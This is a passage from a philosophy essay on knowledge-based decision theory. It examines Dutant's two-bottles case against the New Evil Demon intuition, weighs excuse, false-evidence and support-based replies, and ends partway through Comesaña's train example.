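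In the Bad case, Sarah walks to the spot because she falsely believes that the car is there. So it may seem that she does the rational thing but not for a good reason. Dutant accepts Errol Lord's reply to this further worry. If Sarah hadn't remembered parking there, she would have stopped believing that the car was there. Her decision is therefore sensitive to something she knows, and Lord thinks this is enough for her to be acting rationally.

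### Two bottles of water

Walking is so much better than the bus that a tiny risk of theft makes no difference to what Sarah should do. In Dutant's counterexample, neither option has such an advantage. You are about to go on a bike trip and need a bottle of water. In the Good case, you know there is a bottle in the basement and another in the garage. Both take the same effort to fetch, and either would be worth 1 to you.

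In the mixed case, your partner has, for some unusual reason, taken the bottle from the garage. Everything else is the same. You still know that there is a bottle in the basement. You don't know that there is one in the garage, because there isn't, but you are as sure of it as ever and have no reason for doubt. Both propositions matter to your choice, and the situation is a Good case for the one about the basement and a Bad case for the one about the garage.

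In the Good case, your knowledge rules out every state in which either bottle is missing. It leaves open plenty of other questions, such as whether it will snow next winter, but the answers don't affect your choice. So the table needs only one column:

| | Bottles in both places |
|---|---|
| Go to the basement | 1 |
| Go to the garage | 1 |

In the mixed case it needs a second:

| | Bottles in both places | Bottle only in the basement |
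|---|---|---|
| Go to the basement | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the garage | 1 | 0 |

Call an act choice-worthy if it is one of the acts you could rationally choose. Dutant's argument then has four premises:

1. In the Good case, the table with one column shows exactly what your knowledge leaves open.
2. In the mixed case, the table with two columns does.
3. Going to the garage is choice-worthy in the table with one column, because it is as good as the alternative.
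4. Going to the garage isn't choice-worthy in the table with two columns, because going to the basement weakly dominates it.

According to knowledge-based decision theory, the table that shows what your knowledge leaves open also shows what it is rational for you to do. Together with the four premises, this implies:

5. It is rational for you to go to the garage in the Good case, but not in the mixed case.

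But the two cases seem exactly the same to you, and your mistake about the garage is as blameless as Sarah's mistake about her car. According to the New Evil Demon intuition, going to the garage must be rational in both cases or in neither. So if the four premises are true, either the theory or the intuition is false.

The last premise relies on weak dominance, but expected utility gives the same result if there is any positive probability that the garage is empty. Let q be this probability, given what you know in the mixed case:

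EU(basement) = 1

EU(garage) = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

If q is 0.02, for example, going to the garage is worth 0.98. In the Good case, you know the garage bottle is there, so the probability that it is missing is 0 and both acts are worth 1.

Dutant's two acts are tied in the Good case, but the clash doesn't depend on a tie. Suppose the garage is slightly nearer, which makes going there better by 0.01 whatever you find. In the Good case the garage is worth 1.01 and the basement 1, so the theory requires you to go to the garage. In the mixed case, with q at 0.02, the garage is worth 1.01 − 0.02 = 0.99, so you have to go to the basement. Neither act dominates the other in this version, but the theory still requires different acts in two situations you can't tell apart. This happens whenever the garage's advantage is smaller than q.

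The intuition also conflicts with the theory about how confident people should be. In another of Dutant's examples, your usually healthy colleague Bertrand, who has a strong incentive to skip work, calls in sick. In the Good case, his story is true and well supported, and you come to know that he is sick. In the Bad case, he made the story up, so you learn only that he says he is sick. Any reasonable prior gives some probability to his lying. The evidential probability that he is sick is therefore 1 in the Good case and lower in the Bad case, though you can't tell the two cases apart.

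The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection that Nico Silins made in 2005. If your evidence is what you know, and your confidence should match your evidence, then you should be more confident that you have hands than the demon's victim should be that she has hands. The example of the two bottles shows that this difference can affect what someone should do. If it never did, a defender of the theory might not mind it much.

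### Do you really know about the bottles?

Dutant considers six ways to block his argument, four of which challenge his assumptions about what you know. The most drastic is scepticism. If nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind, you don't know that there is a bottle in either place, even in the Good case, so the two cases can share a table. Dutant replies that scepticism is very implausible, and that a sceptic would have trouble explaining how anything can be rational. Scepticism would also be an odd defence of this theory, which was supposed to explain why you may leave out states such as a vengeful God or an ice storm in June. If you knew nothing about the outside world, your knowledge couldn't exclude them.

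A more modest reply is that in the mixed case you lose your knowledge of the basement as well. In a well-known example, somebody drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could so easily have been wrong. Perhaps you are in a similar position once your partner has been moving bottles around. Your table would then need four columns:

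| | Both places | Only the garage | Only the basement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the basement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the garage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither act dominates the other in this table. If a bottle is as likely to be in one place as in the other, the two acts also have the same expected utility. Dutant answers by changing the story so that you are standing in the basement and looking at the bottle. The basement is such a mess that reaching the bottle would take as much time and effort as fetching the one from the garage. It isn't plausible that something your partner did in the garage stops you from knowing that there is a bottle in front of you.

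This version gives a defender a new reply. You can see one bottle and only remember the other, so you are better placed to know about the basement than about the garage. Perhaps that makes it slightly irrational to go to the garage even in the Good case. If you are equally well placed to know about both bottles, the defender could return to the fake barn comparison and say that you lose both pieces of knowledge together. Either way, there would be no difference between the Good case and the mixed case.

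Dutant rejects both parts of this reply. You can be equally well placed to know two things without having learned them in the same way. You might have put one bottle in the basement yourself and heard about the other from a reliable friend. Your friend's information could be out of date without affecting what you know about the basement.

Where you are better placed to know about the basement, the defender has to explain what is wrong with the one-column table. One answer is that you don't know about the garage bottle, because your evidence for it is a little weaker. But then any small difference in your evidence for two options could destroy knowledge. A defender could limit this loss by adopting pragmatic encroachment, the view that what you know depends partly on the choices you face, so that you would lose the knowledge only when the difference mattered to a choice. Dutant replies that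 people choose between nearly identical options all the time, so they would still know much less than supporters of pragmatic encroachment usually think. The other answer is that you know about both bottles but should prefer the basement anyway. Then what you should do would depend on something other than the states your knowledge leaves open.

Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, uses an everyday example to show how common such choices are. David is buying a can of chickpeas from a full shelf. One can has a tiny dent and another has a slightly faded label, so the cans are almost never exactly equally likely to have gone bad. Yet it is rational for him to take any can that is easy to reach and not obviously damaged. If a tiny difference in evidence made a choice irrational, taking almost any can on the shelf would be irrational.

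Bigger differences may matter. In the Red–Blue game, for example, betting on simple arithmetic seems more sensible than betting on a historical date you know. But this wouldn't help the defender, because Dutant has a version in which the proposition you were better placed to know is the false one. In the Good case, you are looking at the bottle in the garage and only remember the one in the basement. In the mixed case, somebody has replaced the water in the garage bottle with petrol. If you should go where your evidence is better, you should go to the garage in the Good case. In the mixed case, you know about the water in the basement and are wrong about the garage, so you should go to the basement, and the two cases again call for different choices.

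The remaining doubt about your knowledge is whether, in the mixed case, you know that the garage contains nothing better than water. If you don't, it might contain a fancy energy drink that is worth 2 to you:

| | Bottles in both places | Basement bottle, nothing in the garage | Basement bottle, energy drink in the garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the basement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the garage | 1 | 0 | 2 |

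Going to the basement no longer dominates going to the garage. But this only helps the defender if you are at least as likely to find an energy drink as to find nothing. Otherwise, going to the garage has a lower expected utility, because compared with going to the basement it gains 1 in the last column and loses 1 in the middle column. Dutant replies that you can be wrong about the bottle and still know a lot about your garage, such as that there are no elephants in it. We can add to the story that you also know it contains nothing better than a bottle of water.

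### Can you ignore the empty garage?

In the mixed case the garage is empty, so nothing you know can rule that state out, and it has to stay in your table. But a defender could try giving it a probability of 0. Both acts would then have an expected utility of 1, as they do in the Good case.

Dutant first asks where the 0 comes from. In this theory, probabilities come from conditionalising a reasonable prior on what you know. In the mixed case, you might know that you left a bottle in the garage last week and that your partner often goes in there. People do sometimes take bottles from garages, so it would be hard to call a prior reasonable if it gave no probability to the bottle having been taken. The 0 would also cause a problem when you opened the garage door and learned that the bottle had gone, because the formula for conditional probability doesn't give you new probabilities when you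 learn something that had a probability of 0.

Dutant adds that even a justified probability of 0 would leave the defender with a dilemma over whether states with probability 0 still count as possible. If they do, going to the basement still weakly dominates going to the garage, just as the ticket that paid £100 if a coin landed heads forever weakly dominated the worthless one. Dutant suggests that you can prefer one thing to another without being willing to give anything up for it, in reply to the objection that it would be silly to pay anything for the better ticket when both have an expected value of 0.

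If states with probability 0 don't count as possible, the defender has in effect removed the state in which the garage is empty from the decision table. But you don't know that the garage isn't empty, so this is no longer knowledge-based decision theory.

The first half of this dilemma won't persuade everyone. Someone who holds that you should simply maximise expected utility, using P(p | K), can say that the two tickets are equally good. She can also keep the empty garage in the table, where its probability of 0 makes it irrelevant. Dutant has to rely on his first response to answer her, that the 0 is unjustified. That response seems good enough, since the mixed case involves an ordinary way for a bottle to go missing.

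Basing the table on what you are certain of could give the same result, but it would again make it rational for the Martian conspiracy theorist to buy his tin foil. Easwaran (2014) describes a framework in which a set of possibilities represents what an agent is certain and uncertain of. Any proposition the agent isn't certain of must be false in at least one of these possibilities. If you are certain that there is a bottle in the garage, the set doesn't need to include a possibility in which there isn't one. You are equally certain in the Good case and the mixed case, so both cases would get the same table.

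The last of the six replies is to accept both tables but deny that it is irrational to go to the garage when going to the basement weakly dominates it. Dominance reasoning can go wrong if your act affects which state you are in or gives you evidence about it, and it also runs into problems when players in a game repeatedly eliminate options. None of this happens in the mixed case. Your partner has already taken the bottle, and your walking towards the garage neither causes that nor is evidence of it. Dutant concludes that an exception here would be hard to justify.

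Weatherson's discussion of chickpeas suggests a possible justification. He distinguishes the question of which option has the highest expected utility from that of what to do. One can on the shelf may be very slightly safer than the others, but finding out which would take David more time and attention than the added safety is worth. Weatherson thinks David should use a simple model of the supermarket in which every undamaged can is safe. David knows this model is false, but he will do better in the long run by using it than by comparing tiny risks. He should still open a carton of eggs before buying it, because cracked eggs are more common and looking takes only a moment.

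Perhaps you can use a similar model of your house, in which bottles stay where people leave them. You would then ignore the possibility that the garage is empty, and it would be rational to go there in the mixed case too.

Another of Weatherson's examples seems to count against this. Frankie Lee can take one of several ten-dollar notes, one plastic and the rest paper. A few paper notes in circulation are counterfeit, but he knows that nobody has worked out how to forge plastic ones. Weatherson says that if Frankie Lee cares at all about avoiding counterfeits, he should take the plastic note. This looks a lot like the mixed case. The basement bottle is the one you know about, just as the plastic note is the one Frankie Lee knows to be genuine, and choosing it has no extra drawback.

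But Frankie Lee can see which note is plastic, and he knows why it is safer. In the mixed case, you think you know about both bottles and have no idea that the basement is special. Frankie Lee would be careless to pick a paper note, but you aren't careless to go to the garage. His example supports choosing a safer option when you can recognise it, but Dutant needs a stronger principle to criticise your choice.

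### The weakest premise

The premises about your knowledge are hard to deny without becoming a sceptic, because Dutant can always add details to the story that secure the knowledge he needs. It is also hard to deny that you may go to the garage when you know that doing so is as good as going to the basement. So the dominance premise is the weakest. Ignoring a small risk is often sensible, and someone who does so may choose a weakly dominated act.

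Rejecting this premise doesn't save the theory, though. If you ignore the possibility that the garage is empty, your table has no column for it. But you don't know that the garage isn't empty, so the theory requires that column. Weatherson's explanation of why your choice is rational is therefore a reason to think that people can leave out states they don't know to be false.

Ignoring the risk also becomes less sensible as the stakes rise. Suppose you are about to cycle across a desert, and leaving without water has a utility of −1,000. If the probability that the garage is empty is still 0.02, going there has an expected utility of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −19.02. Yet if you know in the Good case that there is water in the garage, the state in which it is empty is ruled out, and going there still has an expected utility of 1.

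A defender could say that in the Good case, you don't know the bottle is in the garage once so much depends on it. Weatherson thinks that if you know something, you can properly take it as given in any inquiry you are or should be conducting. Choosing where to get water for the desert is such an inquiry, so if you can't take the garage bottle as given there, you don't know about it, even if it is in the garage. Combined with what he says about chickpeas, this gives a neat way to treat the two cases alike. If the risk of an empty garage is worth considering, you should consider it in both cases, and you don't know about the bottle in either. If it isn't, you may ignore it in both, even though the garage is empty in one of them.

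This seems more promising than any of the six replies Dutant considers, but it changes the theory in two ways. To decide whether a risk is worth considering in the Good case, we need to know how likely it is. We can't use P(p | K), because if you know the bottle is in the garage, the probability that it is missing is 0. So the reply needs a notion of evidence that doesn't include everything you know. Weatherson can accept this, since he no longer thinks that evidence is knowledge, but Williamson can't.

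The reply also means giving up the "only if" half of Weatherson's original rule, that you may leave out a state if and only if you know that it doesn't obtain. In the mixed case, the state you may ignore is the actual one, so you can't know that it doesn't obtain. The "if" half still holds, because in the Good case you can still leave out the states that you know don't obtain. Dutant's argument therefore doesn't refute this half, Knowledge Allows Exclusion, which Weatherson still defends. That principle would conflict with the intuition only if we added that nothing except knowledge can justify leaving a state out.

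The mixed case shows that the New Evil Demon intuition and the view that your table should contain exactly the states your knowledge leaves open can't both be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Some philosophers reject the intuition. *Shadowlands*, a chapter in a volume that Dutant co-edited, argues that if a brain in a vat had experiences just like yours, its beliefs would have a poorer rational standing than yours. Others reject the claim that your evidence is what you know. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that radically different things can play the justifying role of evidence.

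The intuition about demons and vats is easier to reject than the one about the two bottles. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many philosophers think that what you can think about depends partly on your surroundings. Someone deceived by a demon since birth, for example, might have no thoughts about gold because she has never had contact with any. If so, she couldn't share all of your beliefs, and it would be less clear how to compare her rationality with yours. This doesn't apply to the mixed case, in which you have lived an ordinary life and are wrong about one bottle. To save the theory by rejecting the intuition there, you would have to say that going to the garage is irrational even though you have every reason to think there is water there. Dutant keeps the intuition and instead changes how knowledge determines the table.

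## Three answers to the mixed case: excuse, false evidence and support

Someone who likes knowledge-based decision theory can respond to the mixed case in three main ways. She can keep the theory and treat your trip to the empty garage as a mistake with a good excuse. She can let false propositions count as evidence, so that you may leave the possibility of an empty garage out of your table even though the garage is empty. Or she can follow Dutant, who builds the table from what your knowledge supports, which may be more than you know.

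### Wrong but excused

Hawthorne and Stanley expect that people will sometimes break their rule without being to blame. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe has no excuse if he realises that he doesn't know, but we are more willing to excuse him if he doesn't realise it. Likewise, it is excusable to assert something you don't know if you have every reason to think you know it. They argue that you need an excuse only if you have broken a rule, so these cases are no objection to theirs.

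This seems to fit the mixed case. You don't know about the garage bottle, but you also don't know that you don't know, so you have an excuse. Someone who sells her lottery ticket for a cent on the grounds that it will lose has no excuse, because she knows that she doesn't know it will lose.

Timothy Williamson has a more detailed account of excuses, which *Finding Excuses for J=K* (Heil 2022) explains with the example of promises. The primary norm is to keep your promises. A secondary norm is to be the sort of person who keeps them, and a tertiary norm is to do what such a person would do in your situation. You have a justification if you satisfy the primary norm, but only an excuse if you break it while satisfying the tertiary norm.

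For belief, Williamson's primary norm is to believe something if and only if you know it. A matching norm for choice would be to use a table of the states consistent with what you know. Someone with a general habit of doing this would go to the garage in the mixed case as readily as in the Good case, because she too would think she knew about both bottles. So if you go to the garage in the mixed case, you break the primary norm but satisfy the tertiary one.

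A defender of this answer can still explain what the two cases have in common. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, Edwards (2025) considers the idea that you have a justification for an act only if there is an undefeated reason for it and you would have had an excuse without that reason. When there is a bottle in the garage, you meet both conditions. When your partner has taken the bottle, you no longer have the reason, but you still have an excuse.

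But Williamson's kind of excuse is too easy to get. In an example of Jessica Brown's that Heil discusses, two people have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport, and neither gets there in time. Anna often drives the route, and it has never taken her more than an hour. She allowed an hour and a half, but a pile-up stopped traffic across the whole town. The other grandchild hardly ever drives there. While flirting at an office party, he convinced himself through wishful thinking that half an hour would be enough. If he is generally the sort of person who believes only what he knows, anything he does is something such a person would do, so Williamson's account excuses him too.

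Heil's solution is to look at the particular way someone formed a belief. People come to know things by perception, testimony, deduction and so on, and you have an excuse if you did what someone disposed to know things in one of these ways would do. Wishful thinking isn't a way of knowing anything, so only Anna has an excuse. A general disposition to know things isn't necessary for an excuse either. Heil imagines a gullible, short-sighted mathematician who is wrong about most things but excellent at proofs. If a colleague interrupts him and he mixes up two variables, he still has an excuse for his false conclusion. You also have an excuse in the mixed case, because remembering where you put a bottle is a good way of knowing where it is.

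Cohen and Comesaña, in *Rationality and Truth*, object to Williamson with one of his own examples. Something scrambles a woman's brain, and she reasons fallaciously to a conclusion that her evidence counts strongly against, such as that one candidate deserves a job more than another. Williamson thinks she satisfies the secondary and tertiary norms and so has the same excuse as the demon's victim. The demon's victim seems perfectly rational to Cohen and Comesaña, but they aren't tempted to call this woman rational. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that people in such cases don't satisfy the tertiary norm when it is stated carefully. But Williamson then needs another reason to deny that satisfying this norm makes a belief justified.

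If excuses are easy to get, people who reason badly will have them too, so having one won't explain why going to the garage was sensible. If we tighten the conditions until only sensible people have excuses, it is unclear how meeting them differs from being rational. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, treats reasonableness as a crucial part of some standard excuses, which suggests that he would accept at least some of this. Larrauri Pertierra (2026), in *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms*, modifies Williamson's framework to draw finer distinctions between beliefs while still explaining why excused beliefs can seem justified.

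Cohen and Comesaña also point out that if no false belief is rational, we would often have to call people irrational. If your child takes your car keys while you are in the shower, your belief about where the keys are becomes irrational at that moment. Hawthorne and Stanley may not have to accept this because, as Dutant notes, they never settle whether an excusable breach of their rule can be rational. If it can't, they have to call your trip to the garage irrational. If it can, some acts are rational even though a knowledge-based table counts against them, and we need a theory of excuses to find out which.

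Williamson's view is also hard to follow in practice. Cohen and Comesaña imagine somebody who always believes exactly what it requires. When his evidence is misleading, he would have to guess that it is, because he has nothing else to go on. The bottles raise the same difficulty. If you always went to the basement, the theory would permit your choice in the Good case, but it would require you to go to the garage if your partner had taken the basement bottle instead. The three situations seem the same to you, so no policy you could follow gives an acceptable choice in all of them.

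This weakens one argument for the knowledge-based theory. Unlike a theory based on physical chances, it didn't seem to criticise you for turning down a bet on a coin that, unknown to you, had two heads. But a supporter of physical chances can copy Williamson and say that you should have taken the bet, although you had an excellent excuse. Anyone who accepts excuses in the mixed case needs a reason to reject them here. A defender of the knowledge-based theory could reply that it relies on excuses much less often, because people usually know what they think they know but rarely know the physical chances. That is true, but it means that the theories differ here only in how often they rely on excuses.

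Williamson thinks his view has a compensating advantage. He can explain what is wrong with a false belief using the same norm that he uses to explain excuses, while Cohen and Comesaña need a separate explanation. They reply that falsity may not be a defect in rationality. A pianist who leaves notes out of a Mozart sonata plays it incorrectly, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have played it differently.

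Thomas Kelly suggests a compromise in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*. He thinks our evidence includes publicly known facts about the world, which the demon's victim wouldn't have, but isn't limited to what we know. So even radically deceived people can often have justified beliefs about their surroundings. On this view, your belief about the garage could be justified in the mixed case. But that wouldn't give you the one-column table, because evidence can justify believing that there is a bottle in the garage without ruling out that there isn't. To get the same one-column table in both cases, you would need evidence that rules out an empty garage even when the garage is empty.

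### Evidence that is false

In *Being Rational and Being Right* (2020), Juan Comesaña argues that your evidence can include falsehoods. According to Dutant, he holds that your evidence is what you rationally believe without inferring it from anything else. In the mixed case, you remember the garage bottle and rationally believe that it is there. On this view, that belief is part of your evidence and rules out the empty garage just as it would if it were true.

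The case for this view begins with the claim that false beliefs can be as rational as true ones. In Cohen and Comesaña's example, Alan wakes up, sees that the ground is wet, and infers that it rained in the night. He thereby comes to know that it rained. Bernard, who lives far away, also wakes up to wet ground and makes the same inference, but his ground is wet because children have been playing with hoses. If only knowledge is rational, Bernard's belief isn't rational, even though Alan's is.

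Cohen and Comesaña ask what Bernard should think instead. He shouldn't believe that it didn't rain, because he has no evidence for that. Suspending judgement seems wrong too, because all his evidence favours rain. If no attitude is rational for Bernard, the rest of us must face similar dilemmas many times a day.

A defender of Williamson could say that Bernard should be slightly less confident than Alan. Cohen and Comesaña reply that whatever is rational for Alan to do is also rational for Bernard to do. If different degrees of confidence were rational for them, there could be a choice, such as the one between Dutant's two bottles, in which different acts were rational for them too.

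This shows at most that rational beliefs can be false. It doesn't show that evidence can be. Alan and Bernard both know that the ground is wet, and that truth might make it rational for both of them to believe that it rained. We can get from false beliefs to false evidence by applying Comesaña's approach to the bottles:

1. In the Good case, you may leave the empty garage out of your table because your evidence rules it out.
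2. Your choice is rational in the mixed case for the same reason, so your evidence rules out the empty garage there too.
3. In the mixed case, the garage is empty.
4. So in the mixed case, your evidence rules out the actual state, which means that some of it is false.

The main alternative is to deny the first step. Perhaps your evidence contains only things that are true in both cases, such as the fact that you seem to remember a bottle in the garage. Then the empty garage has a column in both tables, and the cases match without any false evidence. But many other states would also return to the tables, as they would under scepticism. Dutant thinks theories of this kind have trouble explaining why our beliefs about our surroundings and the past are rational. You would also lose permission to ignore what you know is false, which was a large part of the appeal of knowledge-based decision theory.

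Comesaña's view, as Dutant describes it, also takes away some of that permission. Alan knows that it rained, but he inferred it, so it isn't part of his evidence. If he has to make a choice that depends on whether it rained, he should include a column for a dry night. Bernard should include the same column, so the view treats them equally, but only by requiring Alan to consider a state he knows doesn't obtain.

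*Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* (Littlejohn and Dutant 2021) rejects the view that evidence can be false. One objection is that your evidence could then be inconsistent, because rational beliefs might contradict one another in a way that truths can't. If they did, no state would be compatible with all of your evidence, so your table would have no columns. You also couldn't conditionalise on your evidence, because a contradiction has probability 0.

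Littlejohn and Dutant also argue that the view is unstable for people who accept it. Conditionalising makes you certain of your evidence, so someone who has never considered false evidence will be certain that there is a bottle in the garage. But if you accept that evidence can be false, you know that your evidence could include there being a bottle in the garage even if there were none. Either you should be less confident than that person, or you have to believe that evidence can be false but that yours never is.

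This could affect what you do. Suppose you can definitely get water at a shop, but going there is worth 0.99 because it is slightly further away. If your confidence in the garage bottle is 0.98, going to the garage is worth 0.98, so you should go to the shop. The unreflective person should go to the garage, because her table gives it a value of 1.

The objection seems to apply to Williamson too, so it is less damaging than it looks. If your evidence is what you know, it can't be false, but you can be wrong about what it includes. In the mixed case you think it includes the garage bottle. You also know that people sometimes think they know things when they don't, which gives you a similar reason to be less confident. The possibility of inconsistent evidence is a problem more specific to Comesaña.

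### What your knowledge supports

In Dutant's own theory, what you know supports a picture of how things are, and you then choose by a table of the states that fit this picture. He doesn't define support in general, but he suggests that your knowledge supports everything you know and never supports something you know you don't know. So it can support the claim that there is a bottle in the empty garage, but it normally can't support the claim that your lottery ticket will lose.

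He also gives a simple model, in which each state settles what you know as well as where the bottles are. One state is at least as good as another if you know everything in the first that you know in the second, and possibly more. Since knowing more means having a smaller knowledge set, we can write this as:

w ≥ w′ if and only if K(w) ⊆ K(w′)

Next we need the best states relative to w. These are the states that are at least as good as w and that no other state improves on:

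top(w) = {w′ : w′ ≥ w, and w′ ≥ w″ for every w″ with w″ ≥ w′}

S(w) is what we get by putting together the knowledge sets of all these states:

S(w) = the union of K(w′) for every w′ in top(w)

Your knowledge supports a proposition p in w if p is true in every state in S(w). Less formally, what you actually know supports p if you would know p in every one of the best positions that, for all you know, you could be in.

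We need only two states for the bottles, one for the Good case and one for the mixed case. In the Good case you know about both bottles, so your knowledge set contains only that state. In the mixed case you can't rule out either state.

| Actual state w | K(w) | States at least as good as w | top(w) | S(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | {good} | good | {good} | {good} |
| mixed | {good, mixed} | good, mixed | {good} | {good} |

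{good} is a subset of {good, mixed}, but not the reverse, so the good case is strictly better than the mixed case and is the only member of top(mixed). S(mixed) is therefore K(good), which is {good}. Each case has a one-column table in which both acts are worth 1, so it is rational to go to the garage in either case.

Dutant calls this an optimistic theory of support, but it doesn't let you assume whatever you want to be true. When the blinds are down, Ragnar's knowledge set is the same whether it is wet or dry. No state in it is better than any other, so S(w) equals K(w), and he has to keep both columns.

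A better view of something doesn't usually put you in a better state either. Suppose you are looking at an unmarked clock and know only that its hand is between 2 and 4. If you were a bit closer, you might know that it was between 2:05 and 3:55. But from where you are, you also know that you don't know it to be between 2:30 and 3:30, and if you were closer, you might not know that you lacked this knowledge. You would gain some knowledge and lose some, so the closer position doesn't count as better.

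The result for the bottles holds only if, in the Good case, you also know everything you know in the mixed case. Otherwise K(good) wouldn't be a subset of K(mixed), and the column for the empty garage would come back. Dutant thinks this condition holds in typical cases of honest error. It is less certain to hold in his version with petrol in the garage bottle. When you look at the petrol, you might know that this particular liquid is clear, which you couldn't know in the Good case because the petrol isn't there.

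He discusses a similar problem about a cat you have never seen before, and admits that the simple model isn't designed to deal with it. He suggests that your knowledge need only support matching propositions in the two cases, rather than the same ones, but he leaves open whether we can define "matching" systematically.

Support can be defined in other ways. For instance, your knowledge might support whatever is true in the most normal states it leaves open. Bottles normally stay where people put them, so this definition also seems to let you ignore the empty garage. Dutant finds it less clear that this definition would stop your knowledge from supporting things you know you don't know.

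### Objections to support

In the Good case you know that there is a bottle in the garage, while in the mixed case you only know things like the fact that you remember it. Surely that is weaker support for the claim that the bottle is there. But according to Dutant's theory, your knowledge supports that claim equally well in both cases.

Dutant replies that we have to consider what a body of evidence leaves out as well as what it contains. He compares three bodies of evidence:

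- p, and it seems that p.
- It seems that p.
- It seems that p, and p is not part of your evidence.

If you have both p and the appearance of p, your evidence fully supports p. If you have the appearance and also the fact that p isn't part of your evidence, your evidence supports p weakly or not at all. Dutant thinks the appearance on its own gives full support, because your evidence then doesn't include the fact that p is missing from it. He concedes that this support depends on ignorance, can be support for something false, and may disappear when you learn more, but he denies that any of this affects what is rational.

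This is harder to believe about your colleague Bertrand. When he is lying about being ill, your knowledge of his good health and his incentive to skip work seems to support the conclusion that he is faking. Dutant again replies that it would if you also knew that his being sick wasn't part of your evidence. One could also reply that you couldn't know he was sick from a story like that even if it were true. Dutant assumes that you could, but the more suspicious we make Bertrand, the less plausible this assumption becomes. If you wouldn't know he was sick in the Good case, your knowledge needn't support his story in the Bad case.

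Probabilities need a similar change, because P(p | K) differs between Bertrand's Good case and his Bad case. Dutant says that you should conditionalise on what your knowledge supports (S) rather than on what you know (K). The probability that Bertrand is sick, P(p | S), is then 1 in both cases, so you should sometimes be certain of a falsehood. Dutant accepts that it is debatable whether you should be certain even of everything you know, but sets this aside as a different problem. His theory also seems open to the objection that he and Littlejohn make to Comesaña, that it is odd to be certain of everything your knowledge supports if you accept that it can support falsehoods.

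The formula works only if the propositions are consistent, and another of Dutant's examples suggests they might not be. Three equally trustworthy witnesses tell you about some missing cookies. One says that Amir ate a cookie, another says that Bertrand did, and the third says that they didn't both eat one. Suppose three situations seem the same to you, and in each you know that a different witness is right. If your knowledge supports the same things in all three situations, it supports all three claims, which can't all be true.

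One option is to accept this and deny that it is rational to believe the three claims together. Dutant prefers to deny that the three situations are possible. If you knew that Amir ate a cookie, you could work out that one of the other two witnesses was wrong. But after hearing equally good testimony from all three, you aren't in a position to know that. So the other witnesses' testimony stops you from knowing that Amir ate a cookie, even if he did.

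In the simple model, what your knowledge supports is always consistent if there are finitely many states. S(w) contains every state in top(w), and top(w) is never empty, so everything your knowledge supports is true together in at least one state. Suppose you know that you don't know all three claims, but for all you know, you know two of them. In the best states, you know two of the claims, and which two varies. Your knowledge supports the claim that two of the witnesses are right, but not the claim that Amir ate a cookie, because in one of these states he ate none.

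Dutant's theory requires that new information can destroy knowledge in other cases too. Suppose you see a red ball, and someone then misleads you into thinking it was a white ball under a red light. Another person really did see a white ball under a red light and learns this in the same way, so she ends up knowing that her ball isn't red. Your situation seems the same as hers, so your knowledge should also support the claim that your ball isn't red. Your knowledge supports everything you know, but it can't support both this claim and its opposite, so you no longer know that your ball is red. Many philosophers already accept that misleading information can destroy knowledge, and Dutant's theory commits him to this view.

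Dutant explains what is rational in terms of what you know, whereas Comesaña treats rationality as basic. One might still suspect that Dutant has given up on knowledge, because support now plays the usual role of evidence, and what it covers looks a lot like how things appear to you. Dutant replies that what your knowledge supports can differ from how things appear. For example, your knowledge might support something you learned long ago when you aren't having any experience of remembering it.

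The theories can also differ about choices. On Comesaña's view, Alan's and Bernard's decision tables include a column for a dry night, because they only inferred that it rained. On Dutant's theory, Alan knows that it rained, so he may leave that column out. If Alan's situation is a Good case that matches Bernard's, Bernard may leave it out too. Dutant's theory therefore keeps more of the original theory than Comesaña's does, including the principle that you can ignore any state you know doesn't obtain.

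### Leaving out the actual state

| Answer | Going to the empty garage | What fixes the table | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Wrong but excused | What you know | It condemns a sensible act, and no policy you could follow avoids this |
| False evidence | Rational | What you rationally believe, without inference in Comesaña's version | Your evidence can be false and perhaps inconsistent |
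| Support | Rational | What you would know in the best states your knowledge leaves open | Thin evidence can count as full support |

Comesaña's and Dutant's answers share another drawback. A knowledge-based table always has a column for the actual state, because K(w) contains w. But in the mixed case S(w) contains only the state with bottles in both places, so your table has no column for the actual state. The same is true if your evidence falsely rules out the empty garage.

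As a result, the actual outcome of going to the garage doesn't appear in the table. In the desert version, the loss of 1,000 wouldn't appear either, and going to the garage would still be worth 1. The table would also give you no reason to look in the garage before choosing, or to bring money for the shop in case the bottle was gone. A knowledge-based table gives you no reason for these precautions in the Good case either, but there you don't need them.

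If you open the garage door and find the garage empty, you can recover. Your latest probabilities gave an empty garage no chance, but the prior gave it some, and Dutant always starts from the prior. Your new knowledge gives you a new S(w), and you conditionalise the prior on that. Before you open the door, though, you can't plan for an empty garage, which is a serious limitation for anyone designing an agent.

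Changing the definition of evidence or support won't avoid this. If the one-column table is right in the Good case, and you should use the same table in the mixed case, then your table in the mixed case leaves out the actual state. The alternatives are to consider the empty garage even when you know about the bottle, or to accept that a sensible trip to the garage can be wrong. Leaving out the actual state seems the easiest of the three to accept when the worst that can happen is a wasted walk, but it is much harder to accept when you are about to cross a desert.

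## Known but not certain: when a mistake would be costly

In the mixed case, you were wrong about the garage. But knowledge-based decision theory can also seem to lead to bad decisions even when you aren't wrong about anything. Most of what we know isn't absolutely certain, and it seems reckless to ignore a small chance of a mistake when it would have serious consequences. We saw a hint of this in the desert version of the two bottles.

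### The train

Comesaña imagines that you have to be somewhere on time. Train A will get you there if it leaves on schedule. A taxi will definitely get you there, but it costs a lot more. You know by induction that the train will leave on time today. You inferred this from other things you know, such as the train's record, which Comesaña calls your basing evidence. This evidence makes it likely that the train will leave on time but doesn't guarantee it, because it doesn't rule out, say, an accident further up the line. He stipulates that, given this evidence, the probability that the train leaves on time is 0.903.

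He leaves the utilities open, except that the taxi has to be the better choice at this probability. These numbers would fit:

| | Train on time | Train late |
|---|---|---|
| Take the train | 10 | −90 |
| Take a taxi | 5 | 5 |

Given your basing evidence, the train has an expected utility of:

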